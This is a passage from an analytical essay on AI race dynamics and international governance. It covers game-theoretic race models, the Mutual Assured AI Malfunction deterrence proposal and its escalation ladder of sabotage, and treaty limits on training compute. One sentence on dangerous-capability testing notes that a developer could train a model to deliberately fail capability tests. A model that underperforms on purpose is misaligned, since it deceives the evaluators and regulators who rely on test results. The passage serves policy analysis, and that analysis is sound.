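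But a player watching from outside does not know whether the rival will deploy, or even whether it can. Suppose the player thinks that, if it waits, the rival will deploy with probability *q*. Waiting has an expected payoff of −50*q*, and rushing is better only if *q* is above 60 per cent. If ruin has a payoff of −1,000, *q* has to be above 96 per cent. So the size of the disaster does affect the decision, unless the player is certain about its rival. Evidence that the rival is not ready could stop the rush, and a false report that it is ready could start one.

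A player that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In the example, a player that expects a 50 per cent chance of disaster from its own system and a 60 per cent chance from its rival's would rather deploy first if AGI were worth anything at all. Both sides can believe that their own system is safer, and neither can easily check.

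The model also treats AGI as a single prize that someone wins at one moment. If abilities arrive gradually and spread quickly, the runner-up gets a larger share of the prize. If that share is a quarter, the suicide region in the example runs from 40 to 160, so the rush starts later but the region is no narrower. The region disappears only when the share reaches about 45 per cent.

Tan's point about shared risk holds even without a single prize. A company or state that releases a dangerous system gets most of the benefit and bears only part of the harm, and this is true of each new model whether or not anyone calls it AGI. But the argument that a player has only one chance and must take it fails in a gradual race, because a state that lets its rival go first with one model can still compete on the next and learn from any accident. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, because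 the harm of ruin cancels out. That conclusion is also weaker when a player thinks its rival might hold back.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Rivals might not be safer if they knew more about each other, according to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than reducing safety.

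The table applies their formulas to two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Neither knows any team's skill | Each knows only its own | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The figures are the chance of disaster, and in this example more knowledge never reduces it. A team that knows only its own skill cuts corners when that skill is low, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both know everything, the leader cuts corners whenever the other is close behind, which can happen even if both teams are strong. But full knowledge can be safer if the teams are less hostile and skill matters little. With enmity at half its maximum and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when both know everything and 78 per cent when each knows only its own skill.

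The assumption that the highest score always wins is unrealistic, because research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker of two states win sometimes. The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where *k* is a state's performance, again its capability minus its safety, and *m* is how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

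States that learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and race harder. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. It is always at least as safe for states not to know even their own capability as to have private knowledge, but no government would choose that.

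Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built up its own force in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four, but it still expanded its force to more than 1,000 by 1965. Better information in 1957 might have calmed this race. The satellite Sputnik intensified competition that year because it publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

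Monitoring might therefore help early in an AI race and do harm near the end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while the rival is clearly years from finishing, but to set off a sprint when it shows that the rival is about to finish. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another race model, finds that the trailing rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, if the two are only moderately hostile or the trailing one is not very capable. In those cases, a wide gap can be reassuring if both sides can see it.

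How decisive a lead in AI would be is unclear. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive (a higher *m*) when developers know which steps lead to success, as when they improve current models with more computing power. They expect *m* to be low when developers are still searching for an idea that works, such as a new way for models to learn. Their model also assumes that somebody wins. If AGI has no finishing line, a small lead matters only if it grows or lasts, as it might with automated research. But a race without a single finish may not be safer. If the loser's tests can also cause disasters, both states in the model take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit.

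These race models deal with accidents, whereas Debs and Monteiro model attacks. Greater openness could make a preventive attack less likely and a careless sprint more likely, and neither kind of model can show which effect would be larger for AI. The race models also assume that whatever states learn about each other is true. They compare knowledge with ignorance and leave out confident mistakes like those of 1957, so they don't justify leaving a rival to guess.

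Governments could also share information about safety without revealing how advanced their systems are, and therefore how close the race is. If a state could show its rival that it tests its models carefully, the rival would have less reason to rush ahead in the belief that it is the safer developer.

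## Deterrence when the line is unclear

A state that cannot tell how close its rival is to AGI may still try to deter it from taking the last steps. This works only if the rival knows which act would bring a response, believes the state would notice that act, and expects it to carry out the threat.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, turned these requirements into a checklist in *Refining MAIM* (2025). By that checklist, a threat deters only if the rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line, and if the threatening state can monitor the line and explain it clearly. That state also needs the means and the will to respond. The rival's leaders must weigh gains against losses, and they must expect the losses from the response to be larger.

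American policy on Taiwan shows that a threat can be vague and still deter. Under a policy known as strategic ambiguity, the United States does not say exactly what it would do if China attacked the island. But everyone knows which act the United States wants to deter, and China could not launch a large-scale invasion without realising it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring a bid for superintelligence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Under MAIM, states would preventively sabotage any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The proposal does not tie this threat to AGI, although Hendrycks and Schmidt later helped write the definition that scores AGI out of 100.

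Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. In their account, rivals could not rely on a promise to use this power peacefully, but they could stop the project, because AI data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and few suppliers can make the best chips. A government that expected its rivals to wreck its project might therefore decide not to start.

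The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. But MAIM works by pre-emption, not retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

The proposed responses form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest response gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend talks about red lines and inspections that would let each side see what the other was doing. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become the default arrangement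 as governments become aware of the possibility.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion", as the main activity to deter. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems developing the next generation without people. He expects such an effort to take months, which would give other states time to notice and disrupt it.

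However, Hendrycks and Khoja also describe a different trigger, writing that rivals would disrupt a project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat. A government that orders its laboratories not to automate their research still cannot control what a foreign intelligence service believes about them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that states may attack to stop progress that is "real or imagined", and that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the actual state of the technology.

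### The dispute over red lines

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a country may tolerate its enemy's missiles for decades and still know what to do if they are launched. AI development has no equivalent of a launch. If the United States edges towards superintelligence, China has to decide which point along the way is intolerable, and the United States can keep each step too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call "salami slicing".

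Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also use deliberately open terms, such as "reasonable", and still constrain people.

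MIRI doubts that a state could monitor whether a rival had crossed the line, even if the line were clear. Training a model to program well also makes it better at AI research, whether or not its developers intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities in advance, and can extend them after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government has to judge those abilities from a distance. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state making it can already detect the activity it threatens to punish.

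Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can start with a rough line and whatever their spies can see, then refine both through continuing talks. If automated research turned out to be too late a trigger, the same inspections could support an earlier one. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because a state can make a threat without perfect information, and some pressure might help it learn more. But the rival has to accept the inspections before the line becomes clear, when it still cannot tell which targets they would give the other side an excuse to attack.

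RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that MAIM would make a crisis more likely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their argument that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could provoke an early attack, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage even without MAIM, so it is better to have an escalation ladder and regular talks. If talks fail, the rival can learn from a mild first attack that it has crossed a line.

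That last reply conflicts with another part of their case. Wildeford and Delaney objected that victims might not know who had attacked them, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters no matter who carries it out. That may be true of the general risk, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to send a message. If sabotage makes a training run fail, its owners have to work out that it was sabotage and not a fault, which country did it, and which of their many activities provoked it. The lowest rungs of the ladder are the safest partly because they are covert, but being covert also makes them the least informative.

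Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a red line cannot be arbitrarily vague, and that threatening sabotage over "vacuous thresholds like 'AGI'" would not effectively shape a rival's expectations. Defenders and critics of MAIM therefore agree that a state should not make AGI the trigger for a threatened attack.

### Ambiguity about the act and about the response

The examples that Hendrycks and Khoja give mostly involve uncertainty about the response. A government that attacks a foreign power grid knows that it is committing a hostile act. It may not know how much damage would bring a nuclear reply, so the trigger is somewhat ambiguous too, but it can avoid the danger by leaving the grid alone, and it usually gives up little by doing so. A government cannot avoid the danger of MAIM so easily, because AI research is a normal commercial activity with large benefits, and nobody can say at what point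 it becomes a bid for dominance.

Delaney offers a closer analogy in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew its jets could fly anywhere unpunished. This is a fair example of a threat that deters even though its trigger is ambiguous. The analogy is limited, though, because a pilot can see the border on a map and turn back, and AI research has no such mapped border.

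The legal analogy leaves out the role of courts. People can live with the word "reasonable" because courts apply it case by case, and the losing side usually accepts the ruling and pays. States have no court to decide whether a research programme was reasonable. Under MAIM, a state would first learn that a rival had judged its programme unreasonable when the rival attacked it.

Cyber deterrence has also had mixed success. It may have helped prevent a catastrophic attack on the American grid, although rivals may have had no reason to launch one in peacetime. It has not prevented lesser attacks. Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that both the United States and China have carried out extensive cyber espionage to steal AI data and intellectual property. Critics of MAIM fear this pattern, in which vague threats seem to work best against extreme acts while rivals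 keep doing many things that fall short of them.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American threat to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons might deter China from launching one against American data centres. If so, this ambiguous threat would protect the AI project that MAIM is supposed to make vulnerable.

An example with invented numbers shows when ambiguity about the act can deter. Suppose a country has automated half of its AI research and believes its rival will attack at some point before full automation. It divides the remaining range into five bands of ten percentage points and thinks the line is equally likely to be in any of them. Moving up a band brings a benefit of 4, whether or not an attack follows. An attack brings a loss of 30 and ends the programme. The next move carries a 20 per cent risk of attack, and so an expected loss of 6, which is more than the benefit,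 so the country stays where it is. It would stay even if the real line were at 90 per cent, so in this case ambiguity restrains it more than a clear line would.

If the country instead thinks there is an even chance that its rival is bluffing, the risk in the next band falls to 10 per cent and the expected loss to 3, so the country moves up. Each time nothing happens, it becomes more confident that the threat is a bluff. It moves up three times, to 80 per cent, then stops because the risk in the next band is too high.

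If the threat was real all along, the country faced a 60 per cent chance of being attacked before it stopped at 80 per cent. A clear and believable line there would have stopped it without an attack. An extra benefit of 2 for reaching full automation unharmed would also be enough to make the country continue to the end, and full automation might be worth far more than that.

Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that deterrence does not require a precise line. But if the line is imprecise, the threat must be very credible, because a sceptical rival will test the line by advancing and may learn where it was only when the attack comes. MAIM's credibility is disputed. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

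### When automated research begins

Automated AI research is a better candidate for a red line than AGI because it is an activity with parts that spies or inspectors could look for, such as large numbers of AI agents running experiments with few people directing them. The spies or inspectors would not have to decide whether the agents had general intelligence. Automated research is also closer to what rivals fear, because it could speed up AI progress directly.

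The automation of AI research has no clear beginning. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual progression, which the interviewers divide into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck at that final stage and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". The participants disagreed about whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. The sample was not representative, since Field and colleagues had invited 182 researchers and recruited some of them because they had written about the subject.

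Hendrycks and Khoja try to exclude the early stages by defining a recursion as *fully* autonomous research, not the AI-assisted research that laboratories do today. This permits current practice but puts the line at the very end of the process, when research could already have sped up enormously. A laboratory could also keep a few employees to approve whatever the machines proposed. Rivals would then have to judge whether these people were really directing the research, which is no easier than judging whether a system is AGI.

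This does not meet the first condition on MIRI's list, because a state could obtain most of what its rivals fear without crossing the line. The line could be set lower, for instance at 90 per cent automation or at a doubling of the pace of progress. But Anthropic and METR could not agree on whether the company had doubled its pace, and two hostile governments would have far less evidence.

Automated research is therefore easier to define than AGI, but it is not much easier to say when it has begun. An obvious case, with thousands of AI agents and no people, would be easier to recognise than AGI, and a threat against it could have some effect. But a state that wanted the benefits would have no reason to automate in such an obvious way.

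### Striking too early, too late or not at all

A state enforcing an unclear line could attack a harmless project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments are likely to judge the balance of power differently. Even an unfounded fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the RAND collection, thinks this fear is exaggerated, because a nuclear power could use decoys, isolated communications and other countermeasures that even a very capable AI would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state that attacked early out of this fear would start a conflict over an exaggerated danger.

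MAIM could make such a mistake more likely by changing how states interpret one another's precautions. Hendrycks and Khoja discourage states from protecting AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a rival strengthened its defences and refused to negotiate, they would take this as ample confirmation that its intentions were belligerent. But companies also protect their data centres for ordinary reasons, such as keeping out criminals and commercial spies, so a state could mistake a sensible precaution for evidence of guilt. Delaney observes that better cybersecurity could also push attackers towards physical strikes, because milder methods would no longer work.

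A state could also notice too late. After the first Soviet atomic test, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington needed persuading. Rehman expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. He thinks neither side is likely to know when a self-improving loop has properly begun, and that people may recognise it only gradually. The delay could be decisive. Mazarr argues that a country which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack.

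Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Suppose the process takes six months and a government needs three of them to become confident that it has started. That leaves three months for the four rungs of their ladder: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities. If the rival needs a month to absorb each message and decide whether to stop, three months is too short, and the government would have to skip some rungs or begin before it was sure. Two years would leave plenty of time. The ladder therefore works well only if the process is slow, and in that case a short lead is also less likely to be decisive.

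The third failure is that a state never responds. Suppose each advance by a rival harms the state's security by 1, and attacking the rival would harm it by 10. The state has no reason to attack over any single advance, but after 20 of them it has lost 20. It could avoid this by announcing that it would respond to the total harm, but it would need a running count that the rival also accepted, and after tolerating 19 advances it would have trouble explaining why the twentieth was worse.

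Low-level sabotage may not solve this problem. A MIRI essay reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects. This slowed both programmes, but its author had never seen such attacks stop AI development. The games were few, and they reflect the assumptions of their designers and players. Hendrycks and Khoja would count a slower race as a partial success. But a delay that affects both sides equally does not change their relative distance from the line, and it gives both a grievance.

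A lower threshold would guard against responding too late or not at all, but it would also cover more ordinary research, which would make the threat less believable.

### False claims and hidden success

A threat of sabotage gives both sides more reasons to mislead each other. A company trying to impress investors by announcing that it has fully automated its research could provoke an attack, even if the claim is false, so its government would want it to keep quiet.

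Claiming to have superintelligence could be safer for a country than claiming to be close to it. A rival that believed the country was six months away would have a reason to attack at once, but it might think an attack was hopeless if it believed the country already had superintelligence. A country that feared sabotage could therefore be tempted to exaggerate its progress.

The threatening state can bluff as well. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences, so the United States might ignore a real one. A bluff could also do damage by itself. If China falsely claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the United States might hesitate to use that model for military purposes.

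The more serious problem is that a state could succeed in secret. Deterrence cannot work if a state expects to finish before anyone notices, and threatening visible projects gives states another reason to hide them. Of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues, 17 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, mostly for commercial reasons such as denying competitors a useful tool. Some expected the opposite, because companies need revenue and investors, their staff leak, and they like to boast about their models. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full model for its own research.

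Arnold regards poor visibility as the main weakness of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that a state would rather accept inspections than face constant sabotage. That is plausible for a state behind or roughly level with its rivals. But a state that had secretly automated its research would have the most to lose from an inspection, and inspectors would need to visit that state most.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, disagrees more fundamentally with the idea that ambiguity is useful. She argues that uncertainty about rivals' abilities, intentions and red lines is more dangerous than AGI itself. She recommends passing through the "pre-AGI zone" quickly and with enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress. Openness could help, though Kreps acknowledges that a state might put itself at a disadvantage if it disclosed its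 progress while its rival cheated. The case for speed is weaker because it assumes that AGI will arrive recognisably enough to end the uncertainty. Without an agreed threshold, governments could leave the zone without knowing it or argue for years about whether they had.

### Whether there is a decisive moment to deter

Mazarr draws a different conclusion from the lack of a clear threshold. He expects superintelligence to come in "a thousand incremental steps", with large advances in some fields and slow ones in others. If no single step gives a country complete dominance, there is no decisive act to prevent, and threatening war over one of the steps adds a new danger without reducing an existing one.

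He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen its infrastructure and public services against AI-related attacks and accidents. The aim is for each side to feel secure enough to tolerate the other's progress. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks without disrupting American progress. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about how AI will transform deterrence.

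Resilience has the important advantage of not requiring a red line. Backup power stations and better cybersecurity are useful whether or not the AI that threatens a country counts as AGI, and a government can start work on them now. They also protect against terrorists and accidents, which threats to sabotage a rival state would do little to stop.

But Mazarr's argument depends on progress staying gradual. He accepts that governments might think differently if a "single, profound threshold" emerged. The most likely candidate is fully automated research. If it turned a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, resilience might not be enough, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. Gradual progress so far does not rule this out. Not all critics of racing reject deterrence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) prefer cooperation but allow that "carefully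 crafted deterrence measures" might help.

Delaney roughly estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working roughly as predicted. The figures are one person's judgement, but they show how a threat can fail even when each step is more likely than not.

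The two strategies also work badly together. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that no single attack can cripple it. A Chinese government that thought in terms of MAIM could see these measures as preparation to seek dominance, and attack before they were complete.

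## Arms control without an AGI threshold

States that find deterrence too dangerous could try to negotiate limits instead. The simplest treaty would ban AGI, at least until developers could show that it was safe. It would also be one of the hardest to apply, because the parties would have to agree on which systems count as AGI.

### What a ban on AGI would leave open

Suppose two states sign such a ban, then one builds a system that does most office work well but cannot learn a new job, and the other accuses it of a breach. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules for interpreting agreements between states, they should start from the ordinary meaning of the words. But AGI has several ordinary meanings, and the system fits only some of them. Both governments could argue in good faith without either being able to prove the other wrong. The convention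 also allows one side to suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other commits a material breach, so a state that wanted to leave the treaty could cite almost any new model as grounds for doing so.

The parties could define AGI in the treaty, but someone would still have to apply the definition and update it. Aguilera Briones uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a state's capacity to challenge, certify and revise a category like AGI instead of adopting one from abroad. If the United States and China wrote the definition, most other governments would lack that capacity.

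A ban on AGI could also take effect too late. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities, so a state might break the ban by accident and find out only after it had finished a model that could be copied.

Some existing weapons bans are vague. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It sets no numerical limit, and nearly every state has joined. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing it. A ban on AGI might likewise express a widely shared norm, but it would not help a suspicious government decide whether its rival was complying.

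### Counting training compute

The usual alternative is to limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) included such a limit in a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead.

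The draft treaty defines 20 terms, but not AGI. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues add a legal presumption that any project exceeding the treaty's training limits without permission is meant to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to establish only how much computing the project used and whether it had permission.

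The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer of such a model has extra duties, including testing it, securing it and reporting serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose the risks the law addresses, and the European Commission can change the threshold or impose the duties on developers of models below it.

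| Text | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties for the developer |
| MIRI draft | Training compute | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| MIRI draft | Further training of an existing model | More than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| MIRI draft | Training compute | More than 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
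| MIRI draft | Connected AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The MIRI limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they chose a low limit because they think setting it too high is more dangerous than setting it too low.

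The two texts also differ in who checks compliance. A developer in the EU estimates its own training compute and has two weeks to notify the Commission once it crosses the threshold or knows that it will. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to report a run above 10²² FLOP before starting it and let inspectors see the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the site, and either could refuse permission.

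The limit on chips is meant to make secret training slow. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, which is more realistic, they would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they could pass 10²² in just over two weeks, so small violations would be easy to hide. A state could also conceal a larger cluster or split the work between many small ones. Scher and colleagues would look for hidden chips through supply records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and espionage.

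Some US lawmakers have proposed other measures. A 2024 bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, set its threshold for data centres at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A data centre of that size would need roughly 100,000 H100s and could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ limit in under three hours at full speed. A more recent draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Accountants can check revenue, but this threshold would miss a secret government laboratory, which has none. The EU's law has a similar gap because it exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes.

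These laws show that legislators can regulate powerful AI without deciding whether any of it is AGI. Another American draft defines terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" but not AGI, according to Rep. Trahan's office in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

### Why a fixed compute limit weakens

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes *C* FLOP to train today, an equally capable one will take

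C / 3^t

after *t* years. The table applies this to two of the limits in the MIRI draft.

| Years from now | Compute needed to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model | Chip limit needed for the same protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | Less than 1 |

After a little over four years, a developer could train such a model with less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no report. At the same rate, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about thirteenfold between August 2024, when the EU's AI Act came into force, and December 2026. A model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP could now match one that took 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in August 2024.

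The factor of three is an average, and a single discovery can exceed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A breakthrough like that might give the parties little warning and less time to respond than a steady decline would.

This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect that without such restrictions, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they do not want governments to monitor those. But research is much harder to inspect than chips, because a researcher with a good idea and no large computer would leave few traces. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which would be easier because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the right skills.

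A training limit also doesn't cover the computing a model uses after training. Reasoning models do better with more time to work on a problem, and a user can run a model many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others, and a computer can check the answer. Twenty attempts give it an 88 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, with no extra training. Better software around the model also improves results. OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, which no training limit would have covered.

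Scher and colleagues accept that this trend could undermine their plan. They want to stop training before anyone has a model that is dangerous to run, because after that a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. Since their November 2025 draft, OpenAI has classified Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, so a treaty signed now would probably need at least some of those controls.

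Compute still has a practical advantage over every definition of AGI, because inspectors from opposing sides with access to the same records should calculate roughly the same amount. They can then agree on whether someone exceeded a compute limit, even if they disagree about whether the limit is still low enough.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A treaty could instead limit what a model can do, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These limits are closer to what governments fear, and better algorithms do not weaken them, because a small model that passes the test for a dangerous ability is over the limit however little computing it took.

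But the tests have to exist first. The Institute for Security and Technology, criticising a proposed US framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), notes that no agreed methods exist for evaluating loss of control, self-improvement, or cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear abilities. The framework would leave a government body to develop these methods later, with the companies it was supposed to evaluate. It would also attach legal consequences to the term "severe risk" without defining it. Replacing "AGI" with "dangerous capability" therefore achieves little if the new term is just as open to interpretation.

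A law can make danger more concrete by setting a threshold for harm. A draft bill by Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would have to predict this harm to block a model in time, and two experts who agreed on the model's test results could still disagree about how many people it might kill.

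Tests are also easier to cheat than a count of chips. A developer could train a model to fail them, test it without its best tools, or improve it afterwards. Inspectors could look for this if they had full access to the model, but a government is unlikely to give its rival that access. A realistic test of hacking or weapons design may also reveal what the examiner knows. And a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Limits on what a model can do are therefore better suited to deciding whether a company may release or use a model than to preventing a state from building one.

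### Automated research and the pace of progress

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is the American proposal that comes closest to limiting automated AI research. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. Its three sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, but the act is not yet law.

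The draft would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs used to develop their most advanced models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use, so they could see much of what foreign observers cannot.

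A limit on how fast capabilities grow needs a scale, and different scales can give very different growth rates. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a regulator using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index would have seen almost no growth, while one using ARC-AGI-3 with its standard setup would have seen an eightfold increase. A company could also hold down its scores on the chosen test while improving its models in other areas.

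Measuring how much AI speeds up research has the same difficulty. METR's range of estimates for Anthropic was so wide that, if the law had limited this speedup to a doubling, the company could have been well within the limit or well over it.

Inputs are easier to count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each job's computing time and purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A company would then have to limit the share of computing time it uses to make its models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and much of the freed capacity goes to serving customers. In a post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI ability driven by automated research) by a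 year.

The labels are the weak point, because a company could call an experiment safety research or customer service when its main purpose was to improve the next model, and some experiments do serve both purposes. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a basic audit could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent. That error might be tolerable in domestic law, where auditors can return and courts can impose fines, but less so between rivals who each suspect the other of secretly racing ahead.

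A simple delay is easier to verify but may change little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, so the training start date was a poor measure of the company's progress.

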